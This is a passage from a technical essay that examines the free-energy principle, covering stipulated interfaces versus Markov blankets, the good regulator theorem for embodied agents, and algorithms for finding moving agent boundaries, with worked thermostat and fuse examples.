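| Doctrine | Descend the slope of the loss with a step size of ¼ |
| Starting state | An estimate of 20 |
| Goal and rule for action | A narrow prior around the desired temperature, and a way of choosing the heater setting |
| Environment and wiring | A room, a thermometer and their connections to the system |

For perception, the doctrine supplies the rest, namely the system's states, readout and update rule. It takes the generative model as given, so errors in that model carry over to the system it produces. If the real thermometer's noise had a variance of 9 rather than 1, a reading of 24 would justify an estimate of only 20.4, but the system would still settle at 22.

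## Which objections still apply to a stipulated interface?

Biehl and colleagues exempt from their critique any approach that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the outset. Smithe's models are exempt because they make this assumption, not because they use category theory, so ordinary active-inference models are exempt too. The exemption doesn't cover Friston's derivations, in which he tries to find the conditions under which such agents emerge in a given process.

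Biehl and colleagues state the exemption in a sentence and don't argue for it. The argument below, which covers declared interfaces, is a reconstruction that compares the definitions of the sparse-coupling condition and the wiring of open systems. Neither their paper nor Smithe's work contains it in this form.

### Sparse coupling as wiring

The four-variable system that Biehl and colleagues used as a counterexample falls into two pairs of equations:

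η̇ = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ṡ = −⅔η − s − ⅔a + noise

and

ȧ = −⅔s − a − ⅔μ + noise

μ̇ = −⅔s − ⅔a − μ + noise.

The first pair describes an open system with state (η, s). It needs only one quantity from elsewhere, a, which is therefore its input. The second pair describes an open system with state (μ, a), and its only input is s. Let the first system show s as its output and the second show a. The wiring then sends each output to the other system:

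(s, a) ↦ (a, s).

These two connections are enough because the system satisfies the sparse-coupling condition. If μ appeared in the equation for η, the inner system would have to output μ as well. Conversely, any two systems connected this way satisfy the condition, because the inner system doesn't output μ and the outer system doesn't output η.

The noise must also respect the division. When Smithe places two stochastic machines side by side, each draws its next state independently, so their probabilities multiply. Over a short time step,

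P(next η, s, a, μ) = P(next η, s | η, s, a) × P(next μ, a | μ, a, s).

Noise in η may be correlated with noise in s, because both belong to the same system. If one disturbance reaches both sides at once, a modeller can add a third machine that produces the disturbance and sends it to the other two.

Parts of this argument have already been published. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) groups the variables in the same way, and Heins and Da Costa call (μ, a) the autonomous states and (η, s) the non-autonomous ones. The 2022 paper also observes that the independence of internal and external paths follows from sparse coupling, without reference to a steady state. The closest published statement is in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), where an agent and its environment affect each other only through "ports" and their joint transition probability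 is a product like the one above.

That paper also calls the ports a Markov blanket, but they are one only in a limited sense. The product implies that the agent's *next* state is independent of the environment's present state, given the agent's own present state and what the environment's port shows. The four-variable system has this property, but in its long-run density η and μ still have a partial correlation of 0.15 given s and a at the same moment.

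Wiring is also somewhat more general than sparse coupling. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees has an output that jumps, so the output can't be a variable s with its own smooth drift. Friston's four groups are the same at every moment, so sparse coupling has no counterpart to a polynomial interface, whose inputs change with its output.

### What the wiring leaves out

The wiring is defined without reference to a long-run density, and a composite need not have one. Suppose we triple the four influences that cross between the two systems, from −⅔ to −2. Each system still settles down if its input is held constant, but once connected they drive each other away from zero, with η and s growing in one direction and a and μ in the other. The composite is as well defined as before, but it has no p\*, so Friston's derivation can't be applied to it.

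Solenoidal flow has no role in the wiring either. In the original four-variable system, each half has no solenoidal flow when its input is constant, because the influences within it are equal in both directions. The solenoidal flow that Friston and colleagues had to exclude appears only when the halves are connected, and the modeller can ignore it.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* distinguishes anatomical connectivity, which is about which brain regions have fibres running between them, from functional connectivity, which is about which regions have correlated activity. A declared interface is like anatomical connectivity, and a Markov blanket is like functional connectivity. This distinction also explains the converse counterexample, which has a blanket but contains weak direct links between inside and outside. The correlations suggest a boundary at s and a,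 but a modeller who declared an interface with only those two outputs would have described a different system.

The table shows what happens to each objection when someone stipulates the interface and builds the agent on it.

| Objection to the derivation | With a stipulated interface | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coupling and stationary independence don't imply each other | Vanishes | The wiring guarantees the first, and no step uses the second |
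| The derivation omits solenoidal terms | Vanishes | The modeller defines the update directly and doesn't rewrite it in terms of p\* |
| A suitable belief density may not exist | Changes form | The modeller supplies the beliefs, but the formula for them must give valid distributions |
| The belief may be far from the posterior | Changes form | The doctrine approximates, and the model may be wrong about the environment |
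| The average flow is not the motion of the average | Vanishes | The update applies to the actual state at every step |
| Someone has to choose the partition | Remains | The modeller chooses it |

The average-flow objection doesn't apply to an agent declared under Smithe's Laplace doctrine, even if the agent is noisy. *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022), a comment on the critique by Aguilera and colleagues, agrees with them that internal states don't generally flow along free-energy gradients. Under the Laplace doctrine, the update follows the gradient by definition. The update rule contains no randomness, but when several systems are connected, each receives random samples from its neighbours, so its estimate still fluctuates. The rule still holds at every step of a single run, without averaging over runs.

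### Inference by construction

Friston's free energy lemma was a claim about motion that was already given, so it could be false. A doctrine takes a statistical model and defines a motion for it, so there is no longer a lemma to prove, but one can still ask how good the resulting inference is.

The difference is clearest in the system that Biehl and colleagues used to refute the lemma, in which a pushes η and μ is independent of everything else. A modeller who wants an agent that tracks η can simply give μ another equation:

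μ̇ = −μ + ½a.

Apart from noise, η obeys the same equation, so the internal state can estimate η from the history of a. Once the starting point no longer matters, the exact posterior for η given that whole history is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Given only the present value of a, the variance would be 17/16.

This agent violates the stationary-independence condition. η and μ have a partial correlation of about 0.24 given s and a at the same moment, because μ retains information about earlier actions. The condition excludes this kind of memory, so imposing it would make the agent worse.

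The Laplace doctrine has its own conditions. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe assumes that every link in the model is Gaussian, meaning that each cause produces a bell curve of observations, and that the belief has a small variance. Free energy includes an average, over the whole belief, of the energy (the negative logarithm of the generative model). The doctrine evaluates the energy only at the belief's mean, which the small variance justifies. In the thermometer model from the previous section, this changes the result by exactly half a nat for every estimate, so it doesn't affect the slope. In a nonlinear model, the error can vary with the estimate, and it is small only if the belief is narrow.

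A narrow belief can still be a poor approximation to the posterior. Suppose a sensor measures the square of a sound source's distance from the centre of a room, with noise of variance 0.01, and the agent's prior is a bell curve around the centre with variance 1. A reading of 4 means that the source is about two metres to the left or two metres to the right, with equal probability. The Laplace belief is a single bell curve, so it covers only one of these positions, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 centimetres. It satisfies both assumptions, but its divergence from the posterior is about 0.69 nats.

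An estimate that starts exactly at the centre never moves, because the slope there is zero. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* sets the belief's variance to the inverse of the energy's curvature at the current estimate. At the centre this gives a negative number, which can't be a variance, so no such belief exists. The objection about existence therefore still applies in a different form, but it is much easier to deal with than the original, because the modeller can check the formula and choose another starting point or family of beliefs.

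The thesis also assumes that the quantities in a belief are uncorrelated, so that beliefs about different links will compose. Neuroscientists call this a mean-field assumption. Suppose a traveller weighs two suitcases together, expecting each to weigh 20 kilograms with variance 1, on scales with a noise variance of 0.1. After reading the total, the traveller should think that if one suitcase is heavier than expected, the other is probably lighter (the exact posterior correlation is −0.91). The mean-field belief can't represent this correlation. Its best estimate of each weight is correct, but its variance for each is 0.09 instead of the exact 0.52. A robot using this belief to decide whether to weigh one suitcase separately would be far too confident in its estimates.

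Smithe also describes the models in the thesis as "static", even though the resulting systems are dynamic. The thermometer model assumes a fixed temperature for each reading. If the readings rise by one degree at every step, the model's answer rises by half a degree, and the estimate after each update stays half a degree behind that answer. This lag hardly matters for a slowly warming room, but a static model would be a poor choice for the four-variable system, where the inside and outside change on the same timescale.

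### The model and the world

Even an agent that performs exact inference under its model may be wrong about its surroundings, because an interface guarantees only that the signals are of the right kind. Suppose the modeller's thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, while the agent's model assumes Celsius. The interface is the same for either unit, since both readings are numbers. Where a Celsius thermometer would send 24, this one sends 75.2, and the agent's estimate settles at 47.6 °C. The agent has minimised its free energy, and its belief matches the posterior under its model, but that belief is 655 nats from the one it would have reached with the correct units.

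The gap between belief and world has no upper limit, because the thermometer's error can be arbitrarily large. The divergence in Friston's version was also unbounded, but Friston had claimed that the belief would match the posterior. Smithe makes no such claim, and uses a separate term, the generative process, for whatever actually produces the agent's observations.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl (the lead author of the critique) and colleagues (2025) define agents in a way that allows their models to be wrong. They describe an agent as a Moore machine with a fixed interface and connect it to an environment. An observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about a second environment, which has the same interface but need not be the real one. This would describe an animal moved out of its natural habitat, whose senses and muscles still work but whose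 expectations fit the place it left.

Under a stipulated interface, the modeller has to test whether an agent's beliefs are accurate by comparing its predictions with what happens, as with any statistical model. I think this is an improvement on a lemma that was supposed to guarantee accuracy and didn't, but it also means the construction alone gives no reason to expect accurate agents.

### Where to draw the interface

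The objection about the partition still applies in full. In the four-variable system, exchanging η with μ and s with a leaves the equations unchanged, so they give no reason to call (μ, a) the agent and (η, s) the environment rather than the reverse.

That division into halves isn't the only one possible either. If the noise in each variable is independent, a modeller can treat the four variables as four small machines with eight connections between them. There are seven ways to sort four machines into two groups, and each gives a valid pair of open systems. The wiring above groups s with the environment, which is odd if s stands for retinal activity. A modeller can instead count the retina as part of the agent by grouping s with a and μ, so that the agent receives η and outputs s and a. The whole system behaves exactly as before, because the grouping doesn't affect how the machines compose.

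A stipulated interface can divide even a system in which every variable affects every other, provided that the interface includes all the variables in each group. Sparse coupling makes a division more interesting, because each group can then have hidden variables, but it doesn't single out one division as correct.

Friston's account has the same problem. *On Bayesian Mechanics* states that the partition assumes sparse coupling. It also states that a blanket is a boundary in state space, which sometimes coincides with a boundary in physical space, such as the wall of a cell, but need not. Virgo and colleagues list drawing the boundary first among the choices an observer has to make, and they doubt that the boundary is an inherent property of the system.

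Pearson's dish of chemicals shows that an interface has to meet few conditions. If the chemicals spread only between neighbouring grid points, anyone can declare an interface along any closed curve on the grid, because the points inside the curve affect the rest of the dish only through the points at its edge, and vice versa. The wiring is equally valid whether the curve follows the outline of a spot, cuts a spot in half, or encloses a patch where nothing is growing.

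## What can be proved about an agent once its interface is given?

A modeller can draw a valid interface around almost anything, so little can be proved about a system from its interface alone. More can be proved if the system also keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret the states of any such system as beliefs about its environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as signals arrive. The conclusion resembles the free-energy principle's, but the proof uses no noise, stationary density or Gaussian distribution.

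The title refers to an older claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates (be isomorphic with it). Virgo and colleagues object that this covers only some good regulators, since others may be needlessly complicated. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. The new theorem, presented at an artificial life conference in October 2025, covers every good regulator, including those agents, but in a weaker sense of "model".

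### Regulating a room

The theorem concerns two machines that share a fixed interface of actions and sensor readings. The agent is a Moore machine with readout r and update u, so in state x it takes action r(x), and a reading s then moves it to u(x, s). The environment is a Mealy machine, whose output can depend on the input it has just received. If the environment is in state y and the agent takes action a, the function e gives the environment's next state and the reading it sends, e(y, a) = (y′, s). One step of the coupled system is therefore

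(x, y) ↦ (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Suppose a room's temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its thermostat can be on or off. At each step, the temperature rises by one if the thermostat is on and falls by one if it is off, but it can't go above 4 or below 1. The sensor reads the new temperature, and the thermostat then switches off if the reading is 3 or above and on if it is 2 or below. There are eight possible steps, one for each combination of temperature and thermostat state.

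| Temperature now | Next pair if the thermostat is on | Next pair if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (on, 2) | (on, 1) |
| 2 | (off, 3) | (on, 1) |
| 3 | (off, 4) | (on, 2) |
| 4 | (off, 4) | (off, 3) |

The observer decides which pairs are acceptable, and these form the good set, G. If the good temperatures are 2 and 3, G contains four pairs, but two of them lead immediately out of it. The room heats to 4 from (on, 3) and cools to 1 from (off, 2). The other two, (on, 2) and (off, 3), lead to each other forever.

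A set of pairs is forward-closed if no step leads out of it. A regulating set, R, is a forward-closed set that lies within G and contains at least one pair. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if such a set exists. The thermostat has only one regulating set, which consists of (on, 2) and (off, 3).

Because G contains pairs, the goal can also concern the agent itself. For an animal that must keep its body temperature within a certain range, G would restrict x and leave y free.

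### Reading beliefs from the regulating set

An observer who knows that the system is in R can work out the temperature by looking only at the thermostat. The belief map ψ records what the observer can work out from each state:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Here ψ(on) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}, so one can read "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2 and "off" as the belief that it is 3. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, so the belief {2, 3} would mean only that the temperature is 2 or 3.

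To define consistency, Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows that the environment's state is somewhere in a set B. The person takes action a and gets reading s. They can then work out which next states are possible, keeping only those that would have come with that reading:

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

The person may also forget some of this and adopt a larger set. A belief map is consistent if, for every state x and reading s,

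update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

In other words, the belief that goes with the agent's next state must include everything that the person would still consider possible.

The thermostat passes this test. If "on" means 2, heating should give 3. A reading of 3 switches the thermostat to "off", which means 3. The belief rules out all other readings, so for those the update is empty and the condition holds automatically. The opposite assignment fails because if "on" meant 3, heating would give 4, but the thermostat would switch to "off", which would mean 2.

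There are 256 ways to assign a set of temperatures to each of the two states, and 26 are consistent with how the room works. One of the 26 assigns the empty set to both states. Among the other 25, only the assignment above confines the believed temperatures to 2 and 3.

Forgetting becomes necessary with a more lenient goal. Suppose the observer accepts any temperature from 1 to 4. The pairs (on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3) and (off, 4) form a regulating set, in which "on" means "1 or 2" and "off" means "3 or 4". If the thermostat is on and the reading is 2, the person in the definition would know that the temperature is exactly 2, but the thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "1 or 2".

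### The theorem and its proof

The theorem also needs a map for goals. For each agent state x, let φ(x) contain the environment states that are acceptable in combination with x:

φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}.

In the thermostat example, with good temperatures 2 and 3, φ(on) and φ(off) are both {2, 3}. An agent is a subjective good regulator if ψ is consistent, ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x, and ψ(x) lies within φ(x) for every x. This means the agent always believes its goal is met. According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator with good set G and regulating set R exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with φ and ψ defined from G and R and the environment itself as its model.

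Two of the three conditions translate immediately. R contains a pair exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R lies within G exactly when every ψ(x) lies within φ(x). It remains to show that R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent.

Forward closure means that if (x, y) is in R, then so is the next pair, (u(x, s), y′). By the definition of ψ, this is the same as saying that if y is in ψ(x), then y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). So if the agent's belief is true now, its belief after the next step will also be true. For fixed x and s, update(ψ(x), r(x), s) is the set of every y′ that can follow from some y in ψ(x) with the reading s. All its members lie in ψ(u(x, s)), which is the consistency condition. Each step is an equivalence, so the consistency condition also implies forward closure.

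The proof is this short because ψ and φ are, as Virgo and colleagues put it, R and G "in disguise". Friston's free energy lemma also became a restatement when q was set equal to the posterior. This theorem differs from the lemma in that it has no counterexamples and Virgo and colleagues openly present it as a matter of interpretation.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that beliefs are true at the start. If the thermostat starts at (on, 3), its belief is 2 and the temperature is 3. At the next step, its belief is 3 and the temperature is 4. The two first agree at the step after that, because the system has then entered R.

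### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues test their theorem on a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. It has one state, one possible action and one possible reading. If the door stays open, the doorstop is a good regulator, so by the theorem it has a model. The belief assigned to its single state is the whole of R. This belief never changes, and it is consistent because anything that starts in R stays there.

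They accept this result and call the model trivial because, although the environment may be complicated, the belief doesn't depend in any interesting way on the doorstop's state. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with each discovery. They describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment and expect many systems of interest to lie between the two, but they leave a theory of intertwinedness for later.

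The definition of a good regulator also doesn't require the agent to affect what it regulates. If a room stays at 2 degrees on its own, a thermostat with a broken heater is a good regulator of the room by this definition. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) compares the world's output with what it would be if the regulator were off. It also treats having a model as a matter of degree, measured by how much knowing the regulator shortens a description of the world.

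The problem extends to things that maintain themselves. Virgo and colleagues state as an informal corollary that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, which sounds very close to Friston's claim about things that persist. But a pebble that stays intact also counts as regulating itself well, and its "belief" is just the set of surroundings in which nothing will ever break it.

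In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani makes a similar objection to earlier regulator theorems, arguing that their definitions of "internal model" apply even to systems that don't use one, so the theorems give no evidence that agents need internal models. For Thobani, a real model makes predictions that represent things in the world and that the agent can use. The thermostat would probably fail this test as well. One can derive a prediction from its belief (if it is on, the next reading will be 3), but no part of the thermostat compares that prediction with the reading.

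The theorem shows how to work out a system's beliefs once someone has decided to treat it as an agent, but it doesn't seem to offer a way to tell agents from other things.

### Comparison with the synchronisation map

Virgo and colleagues see some similarity between ψ and the synchronisation map σ of Da Costa and colleagues, which comes from a stationary state in roughly the way that ψ comes from a forward-closed set. They don't know whether the two results are precisely related. They report that their work grew partly from an attempt to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 monograph to understand its real content.

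ψ improves on σ in two ways. It applies to the agent's actual state, while σ applies to an average, and it always exists. When the internal state can't distinguish between external states, σ may not exist, but ψ gives a larger set of possibilities. ψ assigns a belief even to an internal state that never changes, such as the doorstop's.

The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that an extension to random ones is not obvious. Suppose that at each step the room has a small chance of gaining or losing an extra degree. The temperature can then reach 4 from (on, 2) and fall to 1 from (off, 3). If R has to include every possible next step, then no regulating set exists for the range 2 to 3, however small the chance, and even a thermostat that kept the room in range for years would not count as a good regulator.

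This matters for the comparison because Friston's systems are noisy. In a typical Gaussian steady state, noise can eventually carry the system from any region to any other. The only useful forward-closed set is then the whole space, and every internal state is assigned the belief that anything is possible. So although the theorem doesn't require Friston's assumptions, we can learn almost nothing from it about most of the systems that satisfy them.

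### Beliefs with probabilities

The idea of a belief map comes from earlier work that did use probabilities. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define an interpretation map that assigns to each state of a machine a probability distribution over a hidden variable. The interpretation also includes a model of how the hidden variable changes and produces readings. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever a reading changes the machine's state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives.

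Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that counts up by one for each head in a series of coin tosses and down by one for each tail. One can interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. A count of 0 then means that the two coins are equally likely, a count of 1 means a 75% probability of the first coin, and a count of 2 means 90%. But the same counter is consistent with coins that land heads 90% and 10% of the time, in which case a count of 1 means 90%. Virgo and colleagues stress that nothing in a machine's own dynamics determines which interpretation is correct.

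Noise remains a problem even when probabilities are allowed. The 2021 paper shows that if a finite machine can go from any state to any other on any reading, an interpretation must assign the same belief to all its states. Bayes' rule gives a single updated belief for each prior belief and reading, so if the same state and reading can lead to both "on" and "off", both must have that updated belief. A thermostat whose switch fails once in a million steps therefore has only trivial interpretations, at least if the inference has to be exact. The free-energy principle allows approximate inference, and the paper suggests that a suitable consistency condition may exist for that too.

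*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't fully observe the situation. On Biehl and Virgo's definition, one can interpret a machine as an agent if its beliefs update by Bayes' rule and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. Here too, the agent's model of its environment may be wrong. They contrast this with work in the free-energy literature on identifying which systems contain agents, where the model comes from the actual environment and so can't differ from it.

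### The internal model principle

The internal model principle is control engineering's version of the good regulator claim. It holds that, under suitable conditions, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of model to interpretation maps.

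They assume that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that from then on the controller's changes don't depend on what it observes. The thermostat meets both conditions for temperatures 2 and 3. It reaches its regulating set within two steps from any starting point, after which "on" always leads to "off" and vice versa, so a clock that alternated between the two would do equally well.

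Under these assumptions, the controller behaves like a simplified copy of the whole system, in which each system state corresponds to one controller state. The set of system states that correspond to a controller state serves as its belief about the system's state. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently, but in a very limited way, since observations never affect them and the beliefs of different controller states never overlap.

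The usual form of the principle, in which the controller models only the source of the disturbances, also requires that once the system has settled, each state of that source occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They also point out that a controller that must keep reacting to noise violates the assumption about ignoring observations.

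The good regulator theorem does not require any of these assumptions. For instance, observations matter in the thermostat with the more lenient goal, because when it is on and its belief is "1 or 2", the next reading determines whether it stays on or switches off.

### What the observer has to choose

Virgo and colleagues list three choices that an observer has to make before the theorem can be applied.

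The observer first decides which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies. The definitions treat agent and environment alike, apart from the difference between Moore and Mealy machines, which is a matter of convenience. In the thermostat's regulating set, each temperature is paired with exactly one state of the thermostat, so the observer could equally interpret the room at 2 degrees as believing the heater is on.

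The observer's second choice is the goal, because nothing in the table of eight steps marks 2 and 3 as good temperatures. The observer might get the goal from a designer's specification or, for an animal, from a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. The third choice is how the agent achieves the goal, which means choosing a regulating set when there are several. If every temperature is acceptable, "on" can mean "2", "1 or 2", or "any temperature at all", depending on the set.

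The dynamics still limit these choices. Every regulating set for this thermostat contains (on, 2) and (off, 3), so no observer can treat it as a good regulator that keeps the room at exactly 3. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it, and that the patterns that make such prediction possible are real. Virgo and colleagues take a similar view. They also mention possible ways to remove the observer, such as studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment, but the current theorem requires one.

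The good regulator theorem establishes considerably less than Friston originally claimed. Both accounts describe systems only *as if* they had beliefs. In Friston's, the system's own long-run density was supposed to determine what those beliefs were about and how they changed. In the theorem, an observer attributes the beliefs, so two observers who agree about every step a thermostat and its room will take can still disagree about what the thermostat believes.

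## Can an agent's boundary be found in the dynamics?

An observer applying the good regulator theorem and a modeller declaring an interface must both first decide which variables belong to the agent. They would not have to make that decision if a procedure could find the boundary in a record of the system's behaviour. Friston tried such a procedure on a simulated "primordial soup" in *Life as we know it*.

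The soup's particles move in a viscous fluid and exert short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on each other. A third of the particles can't exert electrochemical forces on the rest. Once the particles had gathered into a blob, Friston tabulated which ones affected which electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected, and called these internal. He then used Pearl's rule to find their blanket, which consists of their parents, their children and their children's other parents. In Friston's picture of the result, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds the inside of a cell.

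Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the simulation required many decisions. Friston counted electrochemical influences and ignored Newtonian ones without giving a reason, and he assumed that the system had reached its steady state when the simulation stopped. He also fixed the size of the internal cluster in advance, so the simulation shows where a blanket falls once someone has chosen the inside. That the blanket surrounded the cluster is unsurprising, since the forces were short-range and the particles closely packed.

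### Blankets in a model and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues trace the problem to two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A *Pearl blanket* is a set of variables in a scientist's model that makes other variables in the model independent. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a boundary in the world, between an agent and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket, because a model's blankets depend on what someone measured and how finely. Brain scans, for instance, record activity in blocks that each contain many neurons, so a blanket in a network fitted to scans can't enclose just one neuron.

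Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make neurons in the spinal cord fire, which moves the leg. If we count the brain's command as internal, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects, and the hammer, because the hammer also causes them to fire. The rain belonged to the sprinkler's blanket for the same reason. Nobody would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because someone could kick the leg, and the kick would then belong to the blanket.

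A philosopher who wants to use Markov blankets to settle where a mind ends needs further premises about what an agent is, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the answer would depend mostly on those premises. They find that a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others uses the term both for a boundary that the system itself sets and for one that the modeller chooses. The paper refers to "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries" and later to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens".

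Ramstead (2021) gave the most direct reply in *The empire strikes back*, arguing that Pearl and Friston blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings, static networks and systems that change over time. Ramstead compared this to the number 1, which is the same number whether we treat it as a natural number or a real one, even though there are infinitely many real numbers between 1 and 2 and no natural numbers.

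The analogy helps the critics more than it helps Ramstead. A statement that is true of the natural numbers can be false of the real numbers, so using it there requires a new proof. Similarly, Pearl's rule is correct for networks without loops. Applied to the influences in Biehl and colleagues' four-variable system, it gives s and a as the blanket of μ, but s and a don't make μ and η independent in the long-run density.

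Ramstead also argues that the free-energy principle is physics and makes no metaphysical claim. On an instrumentalist view, all scientific models are useful fictions, and a blanket is a model of an organism's boundary that data can support or count against. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that Bruineberg and colleagues were attacking. They had already called the instrumental reading uncontroversial and unlikely to interest philosophers who want to know where agents end.

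Other commentators defended a stronger reading. Kiefer and Hohwy replied as realists in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accepted that confusing the two interpretations is dangerous but saw a continuum between them. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) responded to 35 commentaries together in *The Emperor Is Naked*. The first of the three questions they took up was Ramstead's, whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets. They ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free-energy principle.

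### Boundaries that move

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argued that the free-energy principle is less general than its proponents claim. Two of their objections are in tension. One, as Pearson reports it, is that a theorist can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact, so the claim that something has one is hard to refute. The other, according to Beck and Ramstead, is that flames, travelling waves and organisms don't have blankets at all, because the matter they are made of keeps changing.

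Ramstead replied in 2022 that the argument was valid but had a flawed premise, and that newer work on the free-energy principle could answer it. He and Beck later answered that the boundary may move. They admit that a fixed blanket misclassifies a burning fuse. With a fixed blanket, the flame doesn't count as an object, because it passes from one piece of fuse to the next, but any segment of the fuse does, whether or not it is burning.

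Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argues in the LessWrong post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that Markov blankets can't follow an agent around, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a causal network where each node describes one place at one time, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes. If an agent sits still or moves predictably, we can draw a tube around its path through space and time. But suppose a cat will walk to whichever of two mats is in the sun. A set of nodes that includes only the left mat a minute from now will contain the cat on some days and a bare mat on others, while a set that includes both mats will always contain a bare mat as well as the cat.

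Watching where the cat goes doesn't solve this, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before any values are observed. Someone could instead draw a network with a node for the cat, wherever it is. Demski objected that anyone who can do this has already identified the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

Demski later withdrew the argument because a reader named John pointed out that a blanket can be any random variable that makes one part of the system independent of another, including one computed from the whole physical state, and not only a set of nodes. The temperature and lighting at the surface of the cat's fur are such variables, and they move with the cat. John then objected to his own reply, saying that anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably knows where the agent is. Demski answered that one can know that skin temperature and lighting form a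 blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Demski's reply shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Computing the temperature of the fur from a complete description of the room still requires a rule for recognising fur.

Demski and Eisenstat also noticed a problem with defining a boundary by variables computed from the whole state. In a causal network, arrows lead into and out of a blanket, so we can speak of the agent's inputs and outputs, but variables computed from the whole state have no such arrows. One commenter suggested recovering them by building a higher-level causal model in which changing a variable corresponds to changing something in the physical model. A declared interface doesn't have this problem, because the modeller specifies the inputs and outputs from the start.

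### Labelling the parts of a system

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm looks for a moving boundary in a record of many small measurements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse at each moment. The algorithm's statistical model has three groups of hidden large-scale variables: η for the environment, b for the boundary and μ for the inside of the object. Each measurement also has a label ("external", "blanket" or "internal") that can change from one moment to the next. The label determines which group of large-scale variables produces the measurement. While a point on the fuse is labelled "internal", for example, its temperature depends only on μ.

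Two restrictions make b a boundary. The large-scale variables η and μ can influence each other only through b, and a measurement labelled "external" must become "blanket" before it can become "internal", as the label of a food molecule would when it enters a cell.

The algorithm starts from a guess and improves it by estimating the labels from the current large-scale variables, then the large-scale variables from the new labels. It repeats both steps before adjusting the model's other parameters. For each demonstration, Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training at least ten times and kept the run with the lowest variational free energy. This free energy is a score for the scientist's model, and the method does not assume that the fuse minimises it.

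They work with trajectories partly because, as they acknowledge, sparse coupling separates histories but doesn't usually produce a blanket in the long-run density. Trajectories also suit things that don't last, such as a flame.

Moving blankets are far more numerous than fixed ones. At each moment every element of a system has a blanket, so Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket only indicates a possible way to divide the system in two. They say that choosing among these divisions requires one to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself". They add Occam's razor, by which the best division is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system, with the fewest large-scale variables. They compare this to the label "proton", which lets a physicist predict how a cluster of smaller particles will behave without following each of them.

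### Four demonstrations

The first demonstration used Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball strikes a row of hanging balls and sends the one at the far end flying. An older method, based on the forces between the balls, always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. Balls became "blanket" only briefly, when they collided, so the blanket was usually empty. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the blanket, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other was the environment. Beck and Ramstead say both solutions match ways people see the toy.

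The fuse data came from 200 simulated flames, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature measured at 200 points and 800 times. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, its front and back edges as the blanket, and the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs instead labelled the burned part as the object, but these had worse scores. These results are a good answer to the claim that a flame can't be modelled with a Markov blanket.

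The fuse also produced a result that fits poorly with the free-energy principle's usual picture, in which internal states track what lies outside. The internal variable followed the heat the flame released but was hardly related to the flame's position, which the environment's variable tracked best.

The third demonstration used the Lorenz system, which Aguilera's team had used in coupled pairs. In this system, a single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right one, and "blanket" as it crossed between them. This is a sensible way to divide the motion, but it separates phases of one thing's behaviour rather than two things.

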